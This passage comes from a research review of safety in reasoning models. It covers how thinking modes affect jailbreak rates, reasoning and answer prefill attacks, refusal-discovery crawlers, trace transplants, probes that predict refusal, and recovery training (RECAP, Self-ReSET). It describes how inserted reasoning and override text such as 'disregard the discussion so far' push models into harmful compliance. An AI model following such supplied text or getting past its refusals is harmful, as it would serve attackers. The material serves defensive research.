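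| Qwen3 size | Mao and colleagues | Latif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | | 47.1 → 52.8 |
| 1.7B | | 31.7 → 40.8 |
| 4B | | 16.4 → 18.9 |
| 8B | 35.4 → 41.4 | 18.3 → 20.0 |
| 14B | 32.3 → 35.6 | |
| 32B | 30.9 → 41.5 | |

Thinking raised the rate in all seven comparisons. For these figures, Latif and colleagues scored only the answers, so harmful text in the traces cannot account for the increases they found. They also repeated the comparison on only the requests answered in both modes, since a trace that reaches the length limit leaves no answer to judge. The increases were then 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest, and the last was of borderline statistical significance.

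A third study, *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025), tested four established jailbreak methods on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, using requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Thinking raised the success rate in 29 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. On the 8B model, for example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 13.0% of HarmBench requests with thinking off and 26.0% with it on. One method has almost identical figures for AdvBench and HarmBench at every model size, which looks like a copying error, but the pattern holds without that method.

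Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, reached a different conclusion. They assembled 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six subjects and three levels of risk, and rated each answer from 0 to 3 both for how harmful it was and for how easily someone could act on it. They also counted refusals by searching for set phrases. Thinking made the 0.6B model riskier, but it made mid-sized models' answers less harmful and harder to act on, and those models refused more often. Thinking also raised the risk in the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues attribute this increase to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats a harmful request as if it had a legitimate purpose.

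### What could reconcile the Qwen3 results

The studies used different kinds of request. WildJailbreak disguises its requests, and thinking about a disguised request may lead a model to accept the disguise. With a plain request, thinking is more likely to reveal the harmful purpose. This would explain why thinking hurt the 14B and 32B models in Mao and colleagues' test and helped mid-sized models in SafeRBench. It does not explain the increases that Latif and colleagues found at 4B and 8B on requests that were mostly plain, but those increases were small, and a different judge or set of requests could plausibly reverse them.

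The scoring also differed. A yes-or-no judge counts all harmful answers equally, while SafeRBench also rates how harmful each answer is. Thinking could produce more harmful answers but fewer that would help anyone do serious harm. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) includes an example that judges could score differently, in which a user asks for a trading strategy that uses borrowed money to multiply profits on GameStop shares tenfold and ignores the risks. Qwen3-4B refuses with thinking off, but with thinking on it starts to work out what the user wants and how such trading works. A strict judge might call the resulting answer a failure, while a graded one might rate it as fairly mild.

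Scoring cannot explain everything, because SafeRBench also found that mid-sized models refused more often when they were thinking. Settling this would require running plain and disguised requests on the same models and scoring the answers both ways. For now, the evidence that thinking makes Qwen3 easier to jailbreak is fairly strong. The effect of thinking on plain requests is uncertain except in the smallest models, where it is harmful. The evidence for a reversal at very large scale comes only from the 235B model, and size may not be the cause, since that model's training could also differ from the others'.

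All these effects are much smaller than the one in R1. Thinking lowered Qwen3's scores by 2 to 11 percentage points in the table above, while an empty block raised the R1 models' safety scores by 32 points or more. The scoring of R1's traces accounts for part of that gap. Another part may come from Qwen3's off mode, which does not turn reasoning off completely.

### Reasoning after the closing tag

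In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3-8B in no-thinking mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. On the AIME problems, Qwen3's answers averaged 4,062 tokens and the older model's averaged 1,729. They also counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", which reasoning models produce when they check their work or change course. On MATH-500, the older model's answers contained none of these words. Qwen3's contained 646 in no-thinking mode and 83,703 with thinking on, so turning thinking off suppresses most of this behavior.

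The team then had GPT-OSS-20B classify outputs from three sizes of Qwen3. It labeled 92% to 100% of the no-thinking answers as containing reasoning outside the empty block. Such high rates are not very surprising, because a worked solution to a mathematics problem contains reasoning, and the paper's example prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. A training experiment gives better evidence that learning to reason in one mode changes how a model answers in the other. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen2.5 base model only on direct answers and another on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning traces. In no-thinking mode, the copy trained on the mixture averaged 2,971 tokens on MATH-500, against 430 for the other.

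The closing tag can also fail to stop the reasoning when software inserts it partway through a trace. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied two methods that save computing time by closing the block once the model seems sure of its answer. Sometimes the model kept reasoning in the answer and later wrote a second closing tag. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over five mathematics and science tests.

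| Model | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

None of the models wrote a second tag after closing the block themselves. In R1-Distill-14B, second tags were rare when the software had cut less than a fifth of the reasoning, and appeared in about 40% of cases when it had cut more than nine-tenths. The text before the second tag was longer when the software had cut more reasoning, and it contained nearly all the uses of "wait". The models seem to have been finishing the reasoning the software had interrupted.

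Counting second tags misses some of this behavior. When the software skipped the reasoning entirely, Qwen3-14B never wrote a second tag, but the average length of its answers rose from 822 tokens to 2,903. The reasoning had probably moved into the answer without any marker, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were paying too little attention to the inserted tag. In a language model, attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation of the next one. The weights add up to one, and the model derives them from a score for each token. The researchers added a constant $\alpha$ to the closing tag's score while the model wrote its answer. If the tag's weight was $A$, this changes it to

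$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A e^{\alpha}}{1 - A + A e^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, a weight of 1% becomes about 36%. In R1-Distill-14B, that setting cut the rate of second tags from 16.3% to 3.8% under the first method and roughly halved answer length. Adding the same constant to the token just before the tag made the problem worse, so the effect was specific to the tag.

This shows that attention to the tag influences whether the model stops reasoning, but weak attention may not have been the original cause, because other changes worked about as well. Inserting the closing tag twice reduced the rate to 4.4%, and adding a phrase before it that announced the answer reduced it to 0.1%. Extra attention also did little for QwQ-32B, which wrote a second tag in 60.3% of cases even when the software skipped its reasoning from the start. The researchers attributed this to a habit learned in training.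 Zhu and colleagues had counted QwQ-32B among the models that an empty block reliably stopped. The two teams used different tests and measures, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

The continued reasoning often helped. On the MATH-500 problems where R1-Distill-14B had resumed reasoning, accuracy was 91.9%, but it fell to 79.8% when the added attention made the model stop.

These experiments used mathematics and science questions, so they don't show how often a model resumes reasoning after a harmful request. They do make the Qwen3 comparisons harder to interpret, because the "off" condition may still include some reasoning. They also give evaluators a reason to read the whole response, since a model without a reasoning trace may still change its answer partway through.

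### Why the effect on safety depends on what follows

Mao and colleagues examined the traces behind unsafe responses to WildJailbreak requests and found that in nearly 80% of cases the model had first identified the danger. In more than half of those cases, it then concluded that adding a warning would be enough. In most of the others, it interpreted the request as harmless, for example as having an educational purpose. A safe answer can also follow an unsafe trace, as happened in 22.4% of R1's responses on StrongReject.

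Closing the thinking block at the start removes the recognition, the excuse and the chance of rescue. The model then has to choose the first words of its answer directly after the request, and Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training has most of its effect on those words. This would explain why the R1 models nearly always chose a safe opening, although Qi's team studied chat models without reasoning traces. The explanation also implies that the protection lasts only as long as the model chooses the first words itself. An attacker who can close the thinking block can usually write the start of the answer too, and researchers tested this combination across many open-weight models in early 2026.

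## 2025 and 2026: why models follow reasoning they did not write

Unlike early closing, a reasoning prefill gives the model a chance to recover from a bad start. Researchers have measured how often models recover and have proposed several explanations for why they often don't.

### Finding the topics a model avoids

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used prefilled reasoning to try to find every topic a model refuses to discuss, a task they called refusal discovery. Developers rarely publish the data they use to train models to refuse, and a fixed test can reveal only the refusals its makers thought to look for.

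One example is a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Without any inserted text, the model writes in its trace that it should avoid sensitive topics, then declines to answer. If the software inserts a few words claiming knowledge of the subject after the opening think tag, the model describes the student-led protests and answers the question.

The researchers built a crawler to search for topics systematically, much as web crawlers explore the web by following links. The software asks about a sensitive subject and prefills the start of a list of topics to avoid. The model completes the list, and the software keeps the first ten entries and drops duplicates. It then tests each new topic without the prefill, because a model that has to complete a list may name topics it would not refuse to discuss. In this test, the model writes six requests about the topic and tries to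 answer them, and the topic counts as refused if the model refuses at least half the time. Refused topics become starting points for the next round.

The team first checked the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, a chat model whose safety training data is public. The crawler found 30 of the 36 topics in that data (the abstract gives 31), while asking the model directly found 28. The difference was larger for R1-70B, the distilled Llama model, where the crawler found topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions missed. The researchers also compared five places to put the text, using R1 1776, a version of R1-70B that Perplexity had trained to remove political censorship. Putting the text at the start of the reasoning drew out 16 of 17 groups of topics, more than in any other position.

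Compression also changed how R1 1776 behaved. An 8-bit version, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of topics that the full version discussed. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed version, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Evaluators therefore need to test the exact version that people use.

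R1-70B often wrote an empty thinking block on its own and then refused. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96% of the refusals followed an empty block. But when researchers forced an empty block on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three. Jiang and colleagues' high safety scores with empty blocks are therefore unlikely to come from a model that refuses everything. These were everyday questions, though, and the model might refuse more often when harmless requests sound dangerous.

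### Moving a trace from one model to another

A few supplied words can evidently change an outcome, but the crawler was not designed to measure how much of a model's safety depends on its reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, before introducing a method for training models to recover from bad reasoning. For each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, they started one model's trace with the first 200 words of another model's trace, then let the first model finish the reasoning and answer. The supplied words came from the least safe and the safest of five distilled R1 models. GPT-4o judged only the final answers, and the table gives the safety scores in percent.

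| Model that finishes the trace | No supplied text | Opening from R1-1.5B | Opening from R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| R1-7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| R1-8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| R1-14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| R1-32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

Two of the cells work as controls because each model continued from its own opening. R1-1.5B's score fell from 14.01 to 13.31, while R1-32B's rose from 72.20 to 74.44, a difference of about seven requests. Cutting a trace and putting it back therefore has little effect, and the larger changes must come from the other model's words.

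The unsafe opening lowered the scores of the other four R1 models by an average of 36.4%, and the safe opening raised the scores of the four less safe models by an average of 91.7%. Both figures average each model's relative change, so models with low starting scores affect them heavily. R1-1.5B started at 14 and gained 37 points from the safe opening, a 265% increase. R1-14B gained less than two points. In percentage points, the average fall was about 21 and the average rise about 20, so the two openings had effects of similar size.

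The unsafe opening lowered R1-32B's safety score the most, although it was the safest of the five models in normal use. It scored below R1-8B and R1-14B, which had started from the same 200 words. A model's safety score on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it recovers from an unsafe opening. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 58 points when the models wrote their own reasoning, 34 with the unsafe opening and 23 with the safe one. Much of the difference between the models apparently came from how they began their reasoning.

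Qwen3-4B's safety score fell from 95.21 to 84.35 even when it continued from R1-32B's opening. R1-32B was the safest donor but was still less safe than Qwen3-4B, and the borrowed text pulled the score toward the donor's level. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen3-4B's helpfulness score rose from 84.0 to 93.2 when it continued from R1-32B's reasoning, while R1-32B's fell from 97.2 to 88.0 when it continued from Qwen3-4B's. The borrowed text seems to transfer the donor's general willingness to answer, and greater willingness makes a model more helpful on harmless requests and less safe on harmful ones.

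Models also follow reasoning they did not write in mathematics. On MATH-500, R1-1.5B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it was given an opening from R1-32B, and R1-32B's fell from 89.8% to 82.8% with one from R1-1.5B. Peng and colleagues describe this as a general failure to reassess earlier reasoning. However, a strong model's opening may already contain the key step of a solution, in which case using it is sensible. The safety experiment is similarly ambiguous, because 200 words can convey both an attitude to the request and part of a harmful answer, and the scores don't separate the two.

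### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning starts

In June 2026, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora at Princeton University reported in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that a model's decision is often predictable before it reasons. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on harmful requests and on harmless ones that models tend to refuse.

They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation. The researchers took this list from the last layer at the first token of the trace, compressed it to 100 numbers, written $z$, and fitted a logistic regression:

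$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}.$$

The researchers trained the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ to predict whether the final answer was a refusal, as decided by a vote of four safety classifiers. They always tested the probe on requests they had not used to train it.

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. When it labeled each case as a refusal or a compliance, its average accuracy across the two was between 76% and 88%, depending on the model.

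The first word of the trace was almost useless for prediction. A second classifier that saw only that word performed near chance for three models and slightly better for GPT-OSS-20B. *First Token Matters* (2026) offers a likely reason. Its analysis of one reasoning model's layers found that words such as "Okay" and "Alright" dominated at the start of the trace whether or not the model eventually refused. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 evenly spaced points in the input, leaving out the template text. The signal was weak for most of the input and rose sharply near the end. (They call this stage "prefill", an established name for the ordinary processing of a prompt, which has nothing to do with the attack.)

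A probe of this kind may detect how harmful a request seems rather than whether the model has decided to refuse it. Models refuse plainly harmful requests more often than doubtful ones, so such a probe would still predict refusals fairly well. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found a difference between safety concern and refusal in a small study of medical requests. Signs of concern appeared while the model was reading 11 of 14 requests that it went on to refuse, and none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only once the model began to answer. In some cases, the same signs of concern appeared but the model never refused.

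### How much the rest of the trace changes

Ri and colleagues next tested how firmly the beginning of a trace fixes the answer. For each request, they sampled eight traces, cut each one to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight answers from every shortened trace. If a share $q$ of the eight answers are refusals, the continuation variance is

$$4q(1-q),$$

which they averaged over the traces. Eight refusals give a variance of 0, six refusals and two compliances give 0.75, and an even split gives 1. If a coin flip decided each answer, the average would be 0.875, because eight flips often split unevenly.

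The values for all four models were already below 0.2 when the researchers kept only the first 20% of the trace. One would expect a value of 0.19 if 95% of answers agreed. Ri and colleagues concluded that the later reasoning mostly completes a course set at the beginning.

Low variance does not show that the request alone determined the outcome. If four of the eight traces for a request always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance, the continuation variance is zero, even though the outcome depends entirely on which trace is used. The variance also measures only whether answers agree with each other. If the model answered directly from each shortened trace, as the description suggests, all eight answers could be refusals at 20% of the trace and compliances at 100%, and the variance would be zero at both points.

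Other results suggest that such reversals are uncommon. Turning thinking off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model. Between 15% and 34% of traces swung at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. The team generated 100 answers from the text before each swing and 100 from the text after it, and found that 71% to 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference. Usually, at least 95% of answers already went one way before the swing. When a swing did matter, it nearly always moved the answers in the same direction as the text. These models were of moderate size, and the pattern may not hold for much larger ones.

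In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. They sampled five traces for each request and five answers from each trace, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. They then compared the spread of scores across all the answers to a request with the spread among answers from the same trace, a comparison that continuation variance leaves out. In the example of the four refusing and four complying traces, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers and zero within each trace.

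Fixing the trace substantially reduced the spread in all four models, so refusal was not entirely determined before the reasoning began. The models refused some requests regardless of what they wrote in their traces. A probe can easily predict these refusals, which helps explain how the Princeton predictions can be accurate even though refusal depends on the trace in other cases.

Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 requests per model where different traces led to different outcomes, and regenerated the rest of the trace after each sentence. R1-8B often settled on an outcome after the first sentence. For one request, they prefilled different first sentences and sampled 15 continuations of each. R1-8B's average compliance score was 0.00 when the first sentence presented the request as something another person was asking, and 0.98 when it presented nearly the same request as the model's own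 problem to work out. The same two sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in R1-7B. Both models learned from R1's output, and the researchers suggest, but did not test, that the models inherited the association from it.

GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually than the distilled models. OpenAI also trained it to reason about safety policies, which the distilled models were not trained to do. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only requests chosen because the trace mattered, and the models differ in many other ways.

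*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that a model's decision to refuse depends partly on its written trace. The researchers used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal state, to push R1-8B from refusal toward compliance. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original trace stayed in place, 70% when the researchers removed the trace, and 94% when the model wrote a new trace under steering. When they turned steering off and kept only the new trace, 48% of the effect remained. The original reasoning had helped maintain the refusal, and the new reasoning could undo it without steering.

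*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several partly aligned models, a probe's refusal signal stayed high through the reasoning and dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the thinking block. Ri and colleagues measured the distance between the internal states of responses that ended in refusal and those that ended in compliance. This distance was large at the first token, small in the middle and large again at the end. Both patterns could hold if models detect danger in most harmful requests while reasoning, then keep or drop the refusal when they start the answer. That is a guess, since the studies used different measurements.

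### Text after the assistant marker

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) at Huawei found that the same kind of attack text worked far better after the marker that opens the model's turn than at the end of the user's message. They proposed an explanation, based on how developers train chat models, for why a model would accept an opening that someone else wrote.

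In ordinary fine-tuning, the model reads a whole conversation, but the training score depends only on the tokens in the assistant's turn. If $A$ is the set of those positions, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t \in A} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The user's words are part of the context $x$, and the model learns to respond to them, sometimes with a refusal. The earlier assistant tokens, $y_{<t}$, come from a response that the developer wants the model to imitate. Training therefore includes many examples of continuing assistant text and almost none of rejecting it. Li and colleagues say that the model treats anything after the marker as a "gold prefix", or a correct beginning, rather than as an instruction it should evaluate.

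The team measured the difference between the two positions but inferred the explanation from the training method. To support the explanation, they measured entropy in GPT-OSS-20B. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favors a few. It was higher throughout the response when the attack text came after the marker. This is weak evidence, because refusals tend to use predictable stock phrases. An attack that replaced refusals with almost any other text could raise the entropy, regardless of how the model interpreted the supplied words.

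Li and colleagues also argue in a short proof that attention gives a more harmful result when the attack text comes last. They treat that result as a weighted average of contributions from the user's request, the template's special tokens and the attack text. The proof assumes that nearly all the weight goes to whichever comes last, and that the attack text contributes more harmful content than the special tokens. The conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. Taken literally, that assumption leaves almost no weight for the request, which the model must use to produce a relevant answer. The proof therefore shows only how recent text could dominate.

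*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tests this more directly, using answer prefills on small models without reasoning traces. The experiment stopped the early part of the response from attending to the prefilled words. In a base model with no safety training, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Much of a prefill's influence therefore probably comes from a general tendency to continue text, which does not require later training on assistant turns. Such training could still strengthen the tendency, and the template marker could explain why position matters so much in chat models.

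### How a forced opening overturns an early prediction

The Princeton probe can predict a refusal before the reasoning starts, but that prediction describes what usually happens when the model writes its own opening. A prefill replaces that opening, and with it the step that normally connects the early signal to the answer. A few supplied words can therefore still matter, so the Princeton result does not conflict with the transplants.

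The same study of small models shows this separation. A language model processes text in order, so later tokens cannot alter what it computed at the end of the request, and a probe at that point gives the same reading with or without a prefill. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling a stock phrase of agreement cut refusals from 100 to 3 out of 100 harmful requests. The probe still gave the requests that the model now answered an average harmfulness score of 0.975 out of 1.

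The early signal still had some influence when the prefill was weaker. In that test, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse requests the probe rated more harmful, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with two opposing effects: judging a request harmful makes the model more likely to refuse, while the prefill makes it more likely to answer, and a strong enough prefill overrides the model's judgment.

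Steering experiments outside safety also show that changing a model's internal state can change a predictable choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a reasoning model's internal state whether it would call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing that state toward the opposite choice changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The reasoning that followed often supported the new choice instead of arguing against it.

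The transplants remain the most direct evidence for reasoning prefills, since changing only the first 200 words of R1-32B's reasoning lowered its safety score from 72.20 to 35.14. Connecting the two lines of research would require running the Princeton probe on the same requests and checking whether a model is harder to redirect with a transplanted opening when the probe strongly predicts refusal.

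The cause of the habit is less certain than its effects. If the Huawei explanation is right, models should resist better when their training includes bad assistant text to reject, and the recovery training that Qi and colleagues tried on Llama-2 had that result. But a general tendency to continue text would produce the same improvement, because training on refusals after harmful openings makes such refusals a more likely continuation. The success of recovery training is therefore consistent with both explanations.

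## October 2025 to September 2026: training models to recover from a bad start

In 2024, Qi and colleagues tried recovery training on Llama-2, using examples that each paired a harmful opening with a prewritten refusal. Such examples are harder to write for a reasoning model, which may need to change course anywhere in a long trace. In October 2025, Peng and colleagues, who also ran the trace-transplant experiment, proposed RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), which supplies only the bad opening. The model generates the rest, and training reinforces the attempts that end in a good answer. "Counter-aligned" describes reasoning that leads away from the answer the developer wants.

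### How RECAP works

A model can make a mistake by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, so the researchers prepared bad openings for both. For each harmful request, they used R1-7B, a distilled model with weak safety training, to write five traces and kept one that Llama Guard labeled unsafe. If Llama Guard labeled none unsafe, they kept the one it rated least likely to be safe. For harmless requests, they fine-tuned a copy of R1-7B on safety examples alone, which made it refuse too readily, and collected its over-cautious traces. They cut every trace to its first 500 words.

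During training, the software puts these openings in the thinking block for half of the requests. The model continues the trace, closes the block and answers. Other models then score only the answer. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and the supplied opening says to refuse because the question is unsafe. A model trained without such openings refuses, but the RECAP model's trace turns to task managers and keyboard shortcuts, and its answer explains how to use them.

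The scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat what earned a high one. A reward means little by itself, because some requests are easier than others. Group-based methods therefore sample several responses to the same request and compare them with each other. If a group of $G$ responses earns rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

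$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

If the model starts four responses to a harmful request from an unsafe opening and recovers in the first and last, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. RECAP works the same way with 16 responses per request.

Every token in a response shares that response's advantage. For the token at position $t$, training tries to increase

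$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\, \hat{A}_i\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the response. A positive advantage pushes the probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The clipping removes any incentive to raise it by more than 28% or lower it by more than 20% before the model generates new responses.

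With a prefilled request, the calculation covers only the tokens after the opening. Otherwise, a successful recovery would also raise the probability of the unsafe words in the opening.

RECAP uses the DAPO algorithm, which skips a request when all its responses fail or all do well, because there is no difference to learn from. This may be part of why the unsafe openings help. Once a model refuses a harmful request every time, it learns nothing more from that request. An unsafe opening makes some attempts fail again, so DAPO has good and bad responses to compare.

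### What RECAP improved

Peng and colleagues trained R1-8B (the distilled Llama model, which they call DSLlama-8B) and R1-14B on 5,000 requests. Of these, 1,000 were harmful, 1,000 were harmless but likely to provoke a refusal, and 3,000 were mathematics problems, which they never prefilled. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same requests with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) and no prefills.

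The first four rows of the table give safety scores. WildJailbreak and FORTRESS, a set of 500 expert-written adversarial requests, use disguised harmful requests without prefilling. XSTest measures helpfulness on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The last two rows show mathematics accuracy. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs, so R1-14B's untrained scores differ slightly from those in the transplant experiment.

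| Test | R1-8B untrained | R1-8B ordinary RL | R1-8B RECAP | R1-14B untrained | R1-14B ordinary RL | R1-14B RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongREJECT, unsafe opening | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| FORTRESS | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 57.91 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
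| XSTest | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| MATH-500 | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 86.40 | 88.80 | 90.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.00 | 66.67 | 70.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 86.67 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made both models nearly perfect on plain harmful requests, but they were still much less safe when given an unsafe opening. R1-8B gave unsafe answers to about 65 of the 313 prefilled requests after ordinary reinforcement learning and about four after RECAP. The training openings came from R1-7B and the test openings from R1-1.5B, so R1-8B had learned more than to reject one model's text. Those two models are closely related, but the result also held when the team trained Qwen3-4B with openings from a small Llama model. With an unsafe opening, Qwen3-4B scored 99.68 after RECAP and 80.21 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

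Methods that rely on imitation did worse. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised R1-8B's score with an unsafe opening to only 57.51. Backtracking, an earlier method that trains a model to write a special reset token and start over, reached 67.51.

The evidence on over-refusal is less clear than it looks in the table. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered R1-8B's XSTest score by 12 points and RECAP did not, but that drop varied from run to run. When the team left out the mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 90.40 on XSTest and RECAP scored 92.00. In those runs they prefilled only the harmful requests, so RECAP's good XSTest score does not seem to depend on the over-cautious openings.

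RECAP did not measurably reduce math performance. On AIME, a model gets credit for a problem if any of 16 attempts is correct. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the small differences in the table mean little. Peng and colleagues do not claim that RECAP caused the slight gains.

GPT-4o judged most of the safety tests. To check its judgments, three people re-scored 250 responses from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. They rated 92.8% of RECAP's responses safe and 82.0% of those from ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with GPT-4o's 93.6% and 82.4%.

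### The share, length and source of the openings

The researchers also varied the openings on R1-8B. The table shows what happened when they changed the share of harmful requests that had one.

| Harmful requests with an unsafe opening | StrongREJECT, unsafe opening | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.54 | 69.15 | 90.40 |
| 25% | 95.21 | 67.15 | 96.00 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 92.00 |
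| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 89.80 |

Prefilling a quarter of the requests produced most of the gain against unsafe openings. Improving results on disguised requests required a larger share, but the improvement shrank when every harmful request had an unsafe opening. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model trained entirely on bad openings is not trained to start safe reasoning on its own. They chose 50% to balance safety and helpfulness.

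Longer openings helped up to a point. Lengthening them from 100 to 500 words raised the score with an unsafe opening from 92.97 to 98.39 and the WildJailbreak score from 73.85 to 83.71. At 700 words, both scores fell, and the XSTest score dropped from 91.20 to 86.80.

The source of the openings mattered most. In a separate comparison, R1-8B scored 96.81 on the prefilled test after training with unsafe openings, 82.42 with none and 57.83 with safe ones. On WildJailbreak, the scores were 89.50, 63.40 and 33.85. Safe openings lowered both scores because the model could earn the reward by continuing text that was already heading toward a refusal, so it didn't learn to start safe reasoning or correct unsafe reasoning. Developers who train on model traces that already contain good safety reasoning may run into the same problem.

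### Attacks on the whole trace

Peng and colleagues designed two harder tests for a model that has learned to correct itself. One supplies a complete reasoning trace, so the model has to answer immediately. On this test, R1-8B scored 98.08 and R1-14B scored 96.49 when trained with RECAP, compared with 70.29 and 73.48 when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the other test, the attacker tries to undo the model's recovery. After the model responds to an unsafe opening, the attacker adds a sentence telling it to disregard the discussion so far, then inserts the opening again. The score for ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 79.23 in the first round to 69.65 in the third, while the score for RECAP fell from 98.72 to 97.44.

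None of the tests in the paper or its appendices, including the full-trace test, fixes the first words of the answer. The closest is a run of Greedy Coordinate Gradient in which the added string was meant to force an agreeable opening in the reasoning rather than the answer. RECAP scored 88.08 against this attack, compared with 70.96 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

This gap is serious, and the good full-trace result makes it more so. A model whose whole trace has been replaced cannot recover in its reasoning, yet R1-8B was almost as safe in that test as when it could continue the trace. It must have been able to reject the supplied reasoning at the start of its answer, which is the text an answer prefill would replace. RECAP's scores are strong evidence of resistance to supplied reasoning, but they do not show how the model would respond if the attacker also wrote the opening of its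 answer.

The models also correct themselves in their traces. On WildJailbreak, without a prefill, self-reflection appeared in 74.2% of responses from RECAP models and 43.9% of responses from models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. With an unsafe opening, about 69% of first reflections came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, so the model was not just reacting to the end of the supplied text. It is unclear how much these reflections contribute to the safe answers. In the models that Ri and colleagues studied, which had no such recovery training, most changes of direction like these had no significant effect on the outcome.

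### Training on the model's own mistakes

RECAP's openings come from another model and stay the same throughout training. The mistakes of the model being trained may look different, and they change as it learns. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that collects those mistakes during training and starts new attempts from them.

To find them, the method uses a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's safety classifier. As the model writes, the classifier labels each token according to whether the text up to that point is safe. If two consecutive tokens are labeled unsafe, the software cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores it with the request. The store holds 256 examples and discards the oldest to make room for new ones, so the examples stay current as the model changes.

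New attempts start from stored traces if there are any, and from ordinary requests otherwise. The reward is 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful, safe answer to a harmless one, and 0 for anything else. Attempts that began from a stored trace are not stored themselves, which prevents errors from building on each other.

According to GPT-4o's labels for 2,935 partial traces, 94.2% of the traces the guard flagged were unsafe, but it missed 904 unsafe ones, or about a third of the total. The stored examples are therefore mostly genuine, but they probably underrepresent subtle failures.

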